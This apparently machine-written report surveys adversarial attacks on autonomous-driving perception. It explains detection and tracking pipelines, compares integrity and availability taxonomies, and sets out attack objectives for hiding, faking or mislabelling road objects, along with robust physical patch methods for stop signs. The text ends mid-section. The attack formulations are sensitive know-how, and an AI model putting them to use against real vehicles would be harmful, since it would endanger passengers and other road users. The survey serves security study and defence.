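# Adversarial attacks on autonomous driving perception, and why most of them target integrity

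## How a driving system perceives the road, and what an adversarial attack is

Perception is the part of an autonomous driving system that turns sensor data into a list of nearby cars, people, signs, lights and lane lines, and their positions. The system rebuilds this list many times a second and uses it to steer and brake. An adversarial attack on perception deliberately manipulates the scene, a sensor or the software so that the list is wrong, late or missing.

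*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems. It classed 96.3% of the attacks as attacks on integrity, which make a component's output wrong. It classed none as attacks on availability, which stop a component from giving timely and reliable output. This report covers what that imbalance means and whether it still holds in 2026.

### One camera frame, from detector to brakes

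Most driving software is a chain of modules. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, divide the chain into perception, planning and control, and note that each module relies on the previous one's output being correct. Some developers instead train a single end-to-end network that maps sensor data to driving commands. In 2022, Shen and colleagues judged that industry-grade systems were mostly modular, because engineers can more easily debug modules and write fixed safety rules into them.

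Each frame from a forward-facing camera goes first to the detector, a neural network that outputs candidate objects, each with a bounding box, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are far more candidates than objects. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines YOLO detectors that score 8,400 candidate positions in every 640-by-640-pixel image, whether the road is empty or crowded. The system then removes candidates whose confidence is below a threshold, which was 0.25 in most of the *TrackFlood* experiments. A lower threshold keeps more faint or distant objects but also lets through more mistakes.

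The boxes that pass the threshold still include duplicates, because several neighbouring positions usually produce a box for the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes until each has been kept or deleted. In a face-detection exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 boxes pass the threshold and NMS reduces them to two, one per face.

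"Too much" has a numerical meaning. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is about 0.67. Whether NMS treats them as one object depends on its threshold. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 in published systems. NMS would delete the weaker box at the 0.65 threshold used by the system BoT-SORT, but would keep both boxes at the 0.70 used by ByteTrack.

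Each pass of NMS compares the kept box with every box still on the list, so more candidates mean more computation. Some newer detectors avoid this step. *YOLO26* (2026) lists YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 as free of NMS. Both are trained to output one box per object.

A single frame shows where things are but not how fast they move. The tracker estimates motion by linking detections across frames into tracks, each with a position and a velocity. Most trackers use a scheme called tracking-by-detection, and *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) introduced a minimal version that Yang and colleagues still use as their baseline. For every new frame, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements) predicts where each existing track should now be. The tracker computes the IoU between the predicted boxes and the new detections, then pairs them using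 the Hungarian method, an algorithm for optimal matching. Each matched detection then corrects its track's position and velocity.

Detectors make mistakes even without an attacker, so trackers have two settings to compensate. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common arrangement, in which a tracker adds an object only after the detector has found it in a minimum number of frames, and drops it only after a longer run of frames without a match. With settings the paper takes from earlier work, a tracker using a 30-frame-per-second camera needs 6 frames to add an object and 60 frames, or two seconds, to drop one. A false or missed detection in a single frame therefore does not change which objects are tracked.

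Prediction, which some researchers count as part of planning, uses the tracks to estimate where each road user will go next. Planning chooses a trajectory that avoids them and obeys the traffic rules, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, localization finds the vehicle's own position on a detailed map. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, leaving little time for processing. In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recorded over 200 hours of driving by a Pony.ai test fleet and found that perception accounted for 74% of the computing system's response time.

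### What LiDAR and radar add

A camera captures colour and fine detail, which the system needs to read signs and traffic lights, but it performs poorly in low light and does not measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance by emitting infrared laser pulses and recording their reflections as a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. A separate detector then uses the point cloud to place three-dimensional boxes around objects. Zhao and colleagues reported that most Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human input within set limits, relied heavily on LiDAR for perception. Radar emits radio waves to measure range and speed. It keeps working in fog and rain, though Khan and colleagues note that it has lower spatial resolution than a camera or LiDAR.

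Sensor fusion combines these into one estimate of the scene, and it can happen at different stages. In early fusion, the software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image before the network extracts any features, which requires precise calibration between the two sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a LiDAR box with a camera box when the projected LiDAR box overlaps the camera box by more than a set IoU. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) discusses some systems that fuse later still, at the level of tracks. An attacker's false LiDAR object has to survive a comparison with the camera's output under late fusion, whereas under early fusion the false points enter the same network as the image.

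### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers, and distinguishes targeted from untargeted examples. A targeted example makes the model give one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign, while an untargeted example can cause any wrong answer.

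Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, δ is the change, and *y* is the correct answer. The model's parameters θ stay fixed because the attacker alters only the input. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from *y*. The set *S* contains the changes the attacker may make, and the attacker looks for the one that makes the loss largest.

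Mądry and colleagues were considering classifiers, for which *L* is the ordinary training loss. Someone attacking a driving system chooses a loss that fits the goal. Jia and colleagues wanted to make a car vanish from a detector's output, so they built their loss from the confidence scores of the boxes that cover the car. Gu and colleagues wanted to slow the system down, so they used a smoothed count of all the boxes above the confidence threshold. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the definition of an adversarial example isn't limited to inputs that cause wrong answers.

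Finding the best δ exactly is usually impractical, but the gradient of the loss shows which way to move each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step, shifting every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the image back inside *S* if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from such results that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

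An attack's effect depends more on how the change is optimised than on how large it is. Gu and colleagues compared their optimised pattern with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size. The detector found 7.5 objects per frame in the clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with the two kinds of noise, and 10.5 with the optimised pattern. They tested only six frames and call the result indicative.

### Measuring the size of a change

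Researchers usually define *S* by limiting the size of δ, which they most often measure with the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An example with four grey pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), shows the difference.

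| | Pixel values | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 130, 200 | – | – |
| Small change to every pixel | 108, 112, 138, 192 | 8 | 16 |
| Larger change to one pixel | 116, 120, 130, 200 | 16 | 16 |

The two altered versions are equally far from the original in L2, but only the one that changes every pixel stays within an L-infinity limit of 8. Papers often write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031, because they rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Gu and colleagues use it as a standard limit for changes that people do not notice.

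A distance in one norm cannot be converted into the other without further information. Shifting every value in a 640-by-640 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 35. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives an L2 distance of just 1, although that change is easier to see. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such measure captures human perception perfectly.

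Many attacks on vehicles need a different kind of limit. A printed patch can have any colours but covers only part of the scene, so Jia and colleagues define *S* as the set of changes inside the patch and do not require them to be faint. Unlike a digital edit to a stored image, a patch must also keep working as the distance, viewing angle and light change.

### Routes into the system and attacker knowledge

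The formula leaves open how δ gets into the vehicle. Shen and colleagues sort the routes by what the attacker touches:

- Changing the physical scene. The attacker alters the texture, shape or position of an object, for example with a sticker on a sign, a 3D-printed obstacle or a board in front of another car. This route accounted for 63.0% of the attacks in their review.
- Interfering with a sensor. Here the objects on the road stay as they are, and the attacker corrupts the measurement, with laser pulses that add points to a LiDAR scan, false radar echoes, light shone into a camera or sound that disturbs its stabiliser. The share was 27.8%.
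- Compromising software. The attacker gains access to the vehicle's computer or to the development process, then alters messages between modules, runs malicious code beside them or plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. Shen and colleagues counted 11.1%.

Gupta and Passerone instead classify attacks by data, model and input. Their scheme separates poisoned training data, which corrupts the model before the car leaves the factory, from attacks on a car already driving. Neither scheme has an obvious place for the many experiments that directly edit the pixels of recorded video. These experiments test how a model would respond to the altered images, but not whether an attacker could get those images to it. Shen and colleagues excluded studies that assumed digital changes without arguing that they were feasible on a vehicle, so their percentages describe a selected part of the literature.

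Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the target, including the model's parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review assumed this knowledge. A grey-box attacker lacks some of it. In the reviewed papers, the missing part was always the model's internals, though several attacks still needed its confidence scores or detailed sensor specifications. A black-box attacker has no access to any internals, but can build an adversarial example against a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool others. White-box results are therefore best read as a measure of how badly a model can fail, not of how easily an outsider could make it fail.

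### Component-level and system-level evaluation

A component-level evaluation measures an attack's effect on a single model. For a detector, the usual measure is the share of frames in which it misses the target. A system-level evaluation runs the whole driving system in a closed loop, so that each braking or steering command changes what the sensors record next. It measures whether the vehicle stops, leaves its lane or hits something. Researchers can run it with a real car or in a simulator.

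A detection error does not always change how the car drives. A detector may miss a stop sign at long range and still find it in time to brake. The tracker can also keep following an object that the detector has missed. With the settings Jia and colleagues describe, an attack that only hides an object must succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops it. If each frame were an independent trial, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame would succeed in all 60 frames of a given run only about 30% of the time.

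## What integrity and availability mean for perception

A car can drive through a stop sign because its detector missed the sign, or because the detector found the sign too late for the car to brake. The first fault is in the content of the detector's output, and the second is in its timing. Computer security has separate names for these faults. It traditionally recognises three properties that an attacker can violate: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read private information), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Machine learning researchers have kept these names, though they sometimes use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", but they disagree about which attacks belong under each.

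### Definitions written for driving systems

Shen and colleagues apply integrity and availability to individual AI components, such as a detector or a tracker. Integrity concerns whether a component's outputs "are changed by the attacker". Changed outputs can then affect "the correctness of the AI driving behaviors".

It makes more sense to treat integrity as the correctness of the component's output than to count every change an attacker causes as a violation. An attacker then violates integrity only by making the output wrong. If someone leaves a real mattress on the road, a working detector reports an obstacle. That person has changed the output, but the output is correct and nobody has attacked the car's perception.

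Shen and colleagues found that integrity attacks aimed at three kinds of harm:

- Safety hazards. The car may hit a vehicle that its detector missed, or leave its lane because it misjudged where the lane ran. The danger extends to other road users as well as passengers.
- Traffic-rule violations. An attacker may hide a stop sign or make a red light register as green. The owner may face a fine, and the manufacturer may lose its reputation.
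- Mobility degradation. An attacker may make the system report a stationary obstacle or a red light that never changes, so that the car stays stuck. This delays the passenger and can block traffic.

The categories overlap, since an attack that pushes a car out of its lane breaks a traffic rule and can also cause a collision. More importantly, all three describe what happens to the vehicle and the people around it, whereas integrity is a property of the perception component. The same harms can follow from correct output that arrives too late, so a collision alone does not show whether integrity or availability failed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian one second late. Depending on how far ahead the vehicle plans and what its fallback is, that may be too late to act.

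A service is generally considered available if its users can access it when they need it. Shen and colleagues treat the users of a perception component as the other components and vehicle subsystems that depend on its output. A detector's users include the tracker, for instance, and the tracker's users include prediction and planning. A component's availability is then "its capability to provide timely and reliable outputs". Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compromise availability by interrupting the messages going into or out of the component, making its software crash or hang, or causing the vehicle to fall back to a human operator. They count the fallback because it stops the output of the whole AI system.

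### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with the ability of "other users or processes to obtain timely and reliable access" to a system's services. The word "processes" matters for driving because a tracker waiting for a detector is a process. The NIST wording on this point is very close to that of Shen and colleagues.

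An integrity violation, in the same edition, forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. A slow detector that outputs a correct list does not meet the second half of this definition, because the list contains no prediction of the attacker's choosing. It arguably meets the first half, since answering promptly is one of its objectives. In slides about the taxonomy, Vassilev shortened the definition to "Cause incorrect model output", which more clearly excludes a list that is correct but late.

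The taxonomy classifies evasion attacks, which alter inputs to make a deployed model predict wrongly, as integrity attacks. It classifies energy-latency attacks, which increase computation time and energy use, as availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues associate energy-latency attacks with query access, the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions, as a customer of a cloud service can. This association fits cars poorly, because someone who slows a detector with a printed pattern does so by changing what the camera records. The taxonomy calls that capability testing data control and links it to evasion.

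NIST's definitions have changed recently. In the previous edition, NIST (2024) defined an availability attack as "an indiscriminate attack against ML" that tries to break down a model's performance, and an integrity attack as one "resulting in incorrect predictions". The availability definition did not mention time, although NIST already listed energy-latency attacks under it. The two properties differed mainly in breadth. An attacker who ruined a model's predictions in general violated availability, while one who caused particular errors violated integrity.

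The 2025 definition of availability no longer includes the word "indiscriminate", but the idea remains in the chapter on poisoning, which means corrupting a model during training. Vassilev and colleagues count an attack as an availability attack if it degrades an entire model "in order to effectively prevent its use". In one of their examples, an early attack on a spam filter, the attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. After training on these messages, the filter blocked more legitimate mail. A filter damaged in this way still classifies mail promptly, but it is wrong too often for anyone to rely on it.

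The two definitions can classify the same attack on a driving system differently. Suppose an attacker poisons a detector so that it misses most vehicles but still delivers its list of detections on time in every frame. This is an availability attack in NIST's poisoning chapter, but an integrity attack by the main test that Shen and colleagues use, because the attacker has changed the outputs.

The cause is the word "reliable", which appears in both definitions of availability. If reliable output means correct output, every integrity attack also violates availability and the distinction disappears. If it means uninterrupted output, the poisoned detector remains available. Shen and colleagues' examples of blocked messages, crashes and fallbacks fit the narrower meaning. NIST takes an intermediate position, in which a few errors violate integrity and enough errors to make a model useless violate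 availability, but it gives no error rate at which one becomes the other.

The narrower meaning is more useful to an engineer because the two kinds of failure show up in different measurements. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually lowers standard accuracy measures enough to be detected. A latency attack may leave the predictions unchanged, so a monitor that tracks only output quality may miss it, as Gu and colleagues warn in their survey. The engineer must therefore measure processing time as well as accuracy to catch both.

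### Older definitions, from spam filters and intrusion detection

Some of the confusion dates from research on security filters. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) considers systems that sort input into harmful and benign, such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors. It gives them an integrity goal, to "prevent attackers from reaching system assets", and an availability goal, to "prevent attackers from interfering with normal operation".

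They then connected each goal to a type of error. A false negative occurs when the filter accepts something harmful, such as a virus, and this violates integrity. A false positive occurs when the filter rejects something benign, and this tends to violate availability because the filter is denying service to a legitimate user. In one of their examples, a dishonest merchant wants a rival's customers to be blocked as intruders. The merchant achieves a denial of service by making the filter misclassify those customers, without slowing any computer or crashing any software.

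Barreno and colleagues warned that extending their analysis of errors to more than two classes "is not straightforward", and left this for future work. A detector has many classes and must also get positions right, so applying their analysis to driving takes some interpretation. It is reasonable to treat perception as a filter that should let the car proceed where the road is clear and stop it where there is a hazard. A missed pedestrian is then a false negative, which violates integrity, and a phantom obstacle is a false positive, which violates availability because it closes a clear road. Shen and colleagues instead class the phantom obstacle as an integrity violation.

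Barreno and colleagues treat breadth as a separate dimension, on which an attack can range from targeting one input to affecting a whole class of inputs. In their scheme, an attack that hides every car from a detector is an indiscriminate integrity attack. Under NIST's 2024 definition, it would be an availability attack because it is indiscriminate.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks by whether the system still works, and drops the earlier connection to false positives and negatives. An integrity attack evades detection "without compromising normal system operation", while an availability attack compromises "the normal system functionalities available to legitimate users".

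This definition is easy to apply to a spam filter. If one carefully written message gets through, the filter still works for everyone else, so the attack has compromised only its integrity. A car is harder to classify because a detector that misses one stop sign is otherwise operating normally, but the car may crash at the next junction. Whether the attack has compromised "normal system operation" depends on whether the system is the detector or the car, which the definition does not specify.

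Biggio and Roli also summarise known attacks in a table, where they describe both integrity and availability attacks as misclassifications. The availability entry for attackers who control training data is poisoning that maximises errors. The entry for attackers who control only the inputs to a finished model is blank. A latency attack on a detector, which uses just such inputs and need not cause any misclassification, fits their written definition of availability but not their table. Biggio and Roli later studied delay as a goal in itself in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, which they wrote with three others and which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) cites.

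### Confidentiality

The definitions of confidentiality also differ, mostly in what information they protect. Shen and colleagues mean "sensitive information from or collected by the AD vehicle", such as its identification number or its location, which can reveal where a passenger has been. They add that future attacks might use the car's sensor data to extract information about people outside it. Vassilev and colleagues, who call the property privacy, focus on a model's training data, weights and architecture. Biggio and Roli include private information about users, but assume that the attacker obtains it by reverse-engineering the learning algorithm. Barreno and colleagues set no confidentiality goal.

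A competitor copying a detector's weights is therefore a standard case under the NIST definition, but Shen and colleagues don't discuss it. Their standard cases include someone secretly tracking a passenger's car, which fits the NIST definition only if the car's location counts as restricted information in the AI system.

The survey by Gu and colleagues notes that when a model's running time depends on its input, an observer may be able to infer something about the model's internal state by timing it. The survey distinguishes this from latency attacks because the observer does not need to slow the model down.

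### Six cases

The table below applies the definitions of integrity and availability to six attacks. Shen and colleagues classified the hidden stop sign, the phantom obstacle and the permanent red light. The other entries are inferred from the published wording. The column for Barreno and colleagues also depends on treating perception as a filter on the road ahead.

| Case | Shen and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) | NIST (2024) | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli |
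|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a stop sign | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| A phantom obstacle keeps the car parked | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Availability | Availability |
| The system reads a traffic light as permanently red | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Availability | Availability |
| An attacker blinds the camera | Depends on the output | Depends on the output | Availability | Depends on the response | Availability |
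| A correct object list arrives a second late | Availability | Availability | Availability | Availability | Availability |
| A flood of false boxes slows the tracker | Both | Both | Both | Availability | Availability |

The agreement about the late list is weaker than it looks. NIST's 2024 definition covers a late list only if "performance" includes speed, but NIST also includes energy-latency attacks, which suggests that it does. Barreno and colleagues wrote that availability attacks "usually" work through false positives. A late list contains none, but it still fits their scheme because it interferes with normal operation.

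The blinded camera is hard to classify because the definitions do not specify what the software does next. A detector that receives a white image may return an empty list, on time and in the usual format. If there are cars ahead, that list is wrong and the detector's integrity has failed. If the software instead recognises that the image is useless and withholds the list or hands control to a human, the failure is one of availability. Under Barreno and colleagues' definitions, the classification depends on how the car responds. Driving on past unseen hazards resembles a false negative, while refusing to move along a clear road resembles a false positive.

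A flood of false boxes violates both properties, since the detector's output is wrong and the extra boxes delay the tracker. Barreno and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli, would probably classify it as an availability violation alone, because it disrupts normal operation and they do not count the wrong boxes as a separate violation. The classification can also depend on where the component's boundaries are drawn. If a later stage removes every false box, the final list is correct but late, so someone who measures only that list will find an availability violation and no integrity violation.

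### Component and vehicle

The dispute over the parked car arises because the definitions use two different criteria. One is which property of the component the attacker violated. The other is which service was lost, which could be the component's output or the vehicle's ability to drive.

When an attack creates a phantom obstacle, the detector still delivers a list of objects for every frame on time, but the list is false. The planner responds correctly to that list by keeping the car still. The detector has lost integrity but not availability, even though the passenger can no longer use the car. Shen and colleagues classify the attack by how the detector fails. The definitions given by Barreno and colleagues, and by Biggio and Roli, lead more naturally to classifying it by the passenger's loss of the car's use.

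Mobility degradation could reasonably be classed as an attack on either availability or integrity. A car that will not move is unavailable in the ordinary sense of the word, and Shen and colleagues describe the benefit under attack as "improved access to mobility-as-a-service", where access is the property that availability protects. But the attacker gets this result by falsifying an output, which makes it resemble an integrity attack. Faster hardware or a backup copy of the same software would not help, but checking the reported obstacle against another sensor might. Shen and colleagues say only that mobility degradation "can be viewed as integrity in AD domain", and they count all such attacks as integrity attacks.

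It is also hard to reconcile with their definition of availability, which includes forcing the vehicle to fall back to human operators. They report elsewhere that a remote operator usually takes over once a Level 4 vehicle has reached a fail-safe state, and they cite a Waymo vehicle that got stuck on the road. Suppose a phantom obstacle traps a car until an operator intervenes. The integrity attack now also matches one of their examples of an availability attack, although the attacker has done nothing new. A classification should not depend on how quickly the operating company responds. Keeping the two questions separate avoids this problem, because the detector's integrity failed throughout, while the vehicle lost first its movement and then its autonomy.

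The survey by Gu and colleagues uses the term "availability-adjacent" for attacks that prevent a system from acting. It handles them separately from latency attacks because they do not make any stage do more work. A phantom obstacle that keeps a car parked seems to belong in this category.

The separation is just as useful in the other direction, because a component can become much slower without any effect on the vehicle. Consider a detector that normally takes 15 milliseconds, in a system that receives a frame every 33 milliseconds. An attack that doubles the detector's running time still leaves 3 milliseconds before the next frame. If the rest of the system can tolerate the delay, the car drives exactly as before. Gu and colleagues list the factors that decide whether a slower model becomes a system failure:

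- how much of the system's total response time the affected stage accounts for
- how much spare time there is
- whether a cap or timeout limits the extra work
- whether delays build up from frame to frame
- whether other software shares the same hardware
- what the system does with a late result

An attack that multiplies a detector's running time by ten could therefore be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.

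### A rule for classifying attacks

Classifying an attack requires naming a component and the other parts of the system that use its output, then judging the content and timing of that output separately. Suppose the component processes a frame that the sensor captured at time *t* and delivers an output *ŷ* at time *a*. The correct output for that frame is *y*, and the deadline *D* is the longest processing time that keeps driving decisions safe.

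- The attack violates integrity if it makes *ŷ* differ from *y* by more than the component's normal error.
- The attack violates availability if it makes *a* − *t* greater than *D*, or if it prevents the component from delivering any output.

An attack can violate both integrity and availability. The correct output *y* describes the scene when the sensor captured it, not when the list arrived. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so the positions in a list that is a second late no longer match the road. Comparing the list with the current scene would therefore make every long delay an integrity violation as well.

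An empty list counts as an output, because the planner will treat it as a clear road. A missing message or an explicit error signal counts as no output. Wrong outputs do not count as an availability violation, even when there are so many that the component is useless. This rule differs from NIST's treatment of poisoning, but it avoids setting an arbitrary error-rate threshold.

The last step is to record the effect on the vehicle. Shen and colleagues listed three harms under integrity: the car may become unsafe, break a traffic rule or lose mobility. These harms work well here as long as they can also follow from availability violations. A handover to a human operator is a fourth possible result, and no change in driving is a fifth. The rule gives two answers for each of the six cases.

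| Case | Property violated, by component | What the vehicle may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | Detector's integrity | Compliance with traffic rules, and safety if there is cross traffic |
| Phantom obstacle | Detector's integrity | Mobility |
| Permanent red light | Traffic-light recognition's integrity | Mobility |
| Blinded camera | Camera's integrity, because it still delivers an image but a wrong one; also the detector's integrity if it returns a wrong list, or the detector's availability if it withholds the list | Safety if the car drives on, mobility if it stops |
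| List a second late | Availability of whichever component caused the delay | Safety if something ahead requires a quick response, otherwise possibly nothing |
| Flood of false boxes | Detector's integrity, and the tracker's availability if it misses its deadline | Safety, or mobility if a fallback stops the car |

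## Attacks on camera-based detection of objects, signs, lights and lanes

Most research on attacking driving systems concerns the camera. Shen and colleagues found that more than 86% of the work in their review targeted perception. Of that work, 60.0% targeted cameras and 21.5% targeted LiDAR. Stop sign detection was the most common target, and much of what researchers know about physical attacks comes from experiments on stop signs.

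### Hiding, creation and mislabelling

Many detectors give each candidate box a confidence *c*, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and class scores *p*, which estimate what that object is. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLO v2, which lays a 19-by-19 grid over the image and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. YOLO v2 multiplies each box's confidence by its highest class score and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. An attacker can alter the detector's output by changing either kind of score.

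A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected. The product has to fall below the threshold in every box that covers the object, because the detector needs only one surviving box to report it. A simple loss is therefore the highest stop-sign product anywhere in the image, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \max_i \; c_i \, p_i(\text{stop sign})$$

A creation attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. One box is enough, so the attacker picks a box *j* and a class *t* and minimises

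$$L_{\text{create}} = 1 - c_j \, p_j(t)$$

Eykholt and colleagues did this in two steps. They raised the box's confidence until it was high enough, then worked on the class score.

A mislabelling attack leaves the object detected but changes its class. The box confidence has to stay high while the wrong class overtakes the right one in all *m* boxes that cover the object, which suggests the loss

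$$L_{\text{mislabel}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i(t)$$

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) minimised an average of this kind to attack Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain objects and then classifies each region.

The invented scores below show how each objective changes the output of a detector with a threshold of 0.25, YOLO v2's default.

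| Case | Box confidence | Stop-sign score | Person score | Highest product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered stop sign | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.86 | Stop sign |
| Hiding | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.19 | Nothing |
| Mislabelling | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Person |
| Creation on a bare wall | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.42 | Stop sign |

In theory, creating a false object looks easier than hiding a real one. The attacker needs to produce only one box, rather than suppress every box around an object, and the effect has to last for fewer frames, because trackers add new objects sooner than they drop lost ones. Mislabelling has the least certain effect on the car, which may still brake if it mistakes a stop sign for a person.

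*AdROD* (2026) also counts an attack as successful when the detector identifies the right object but puts the box in the wrong place, so that its IoU with the true box is low.

All these attacks violate the detector's integrity, because they falsify its list without needing to delay it. That includes creation stickers, although Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use them for "Denial of Service" attacks on road-sign detectors.

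### The dispute over moving cameras

Researchers at first disagreed about whether adversarial examples threatened vehicles. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that earlier physical experiments had used photographs of a printed image taken up close from a single position. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. If a pattern fools the detector from only a few of them, the detections in most frames will still be correct, and so will the car's decision.

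Lu and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs of stop signs. They cropped each sign, altered it with three standard methods to fool a YOLO detector, printed the results on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances corresponded to a few metres on the road. The changes were large. For the fast gradient sign method, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 51 out of 255, over six times the usual limit of 8.

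At 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut the detection rate from 65% for unaltered prints to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it cut the rate only from 28% to 27%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the camera's fixed resolution. If a sign is 90 pixels wide in one frame and 30 in another, each pixel in the smaller image averages nine from the larger one, which blurs away a fine pattern.

The results at 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they seem, because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance, leaving few for an attack to hide. Lu and colleagues had also optimised the patterns for a single digital image, without trying to make them work from other viewpoints. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

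Another team had made physical stop signs that fooled a classifier from various distances and angles. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published by the same group in October 2017, reports that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected those signs. The classifier had received images already cropped to the sign, while a detector must find the sign first, and the box it draws shifts slightly each time. The paper argues that these shifts probably disrupt the adversarial pattern.

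Shen and colleagues credit two papers from 2018 with overturning the early confidence, but Lu and colleagues had already abandoned much of it by December 2017. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described a method that fooled both detectors and also worked on physical objects, though it needed large changes. Chen and colleagues criticized the altered stop sign, saying it stood out so poorly from its background that even a person would find it hard to see.

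### Expectation over transformation

The technique that answered the question Lu and colleagues had posed is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers. An ordinary attack looks for the change δ that maximises the loss on one image. Expectation over transformation looks for the change that maximises the average loss over a whole range of views:

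$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y) \,\big]$$

Each transformation *t* turns the altered object into what a camera might record, by shrinking it, rotating it, changing the light or adding noise. *T* is the distribution of transformations the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The other symbols are the same as in the single-image problem.

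The attacker can't compute this average over every possible view, so they estimate it. At each step, they apply a few random transformations to the current pattern, calculate the gradient of the loss for each one, and update the pattern using the average gradient. A pattern that works at only one viewing distance has a low average. Suppose one pattern fools a model 99% of the time at 5 metres but only 5% at 10 metres and 2% at 20 metres, while another manages 80%, 75% and 70%. The first pattern averages about 35%, and the second averages 75%.

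Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

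Making a pattern robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger and more visible change. The attacker also has to guess which transformations will occur in practice, and the pattern may fail under others. Much of the later work on physical attacks improves these guesses.

### Three demonstrations on stop signs

Athalye and colleagues had fooled classifiers, so the October objection about detectors remained unanswered. Eykholt and colleagues addressed it by averaging over the sign's position and rotation within the image as well, after finding that their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the frame. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from further away.

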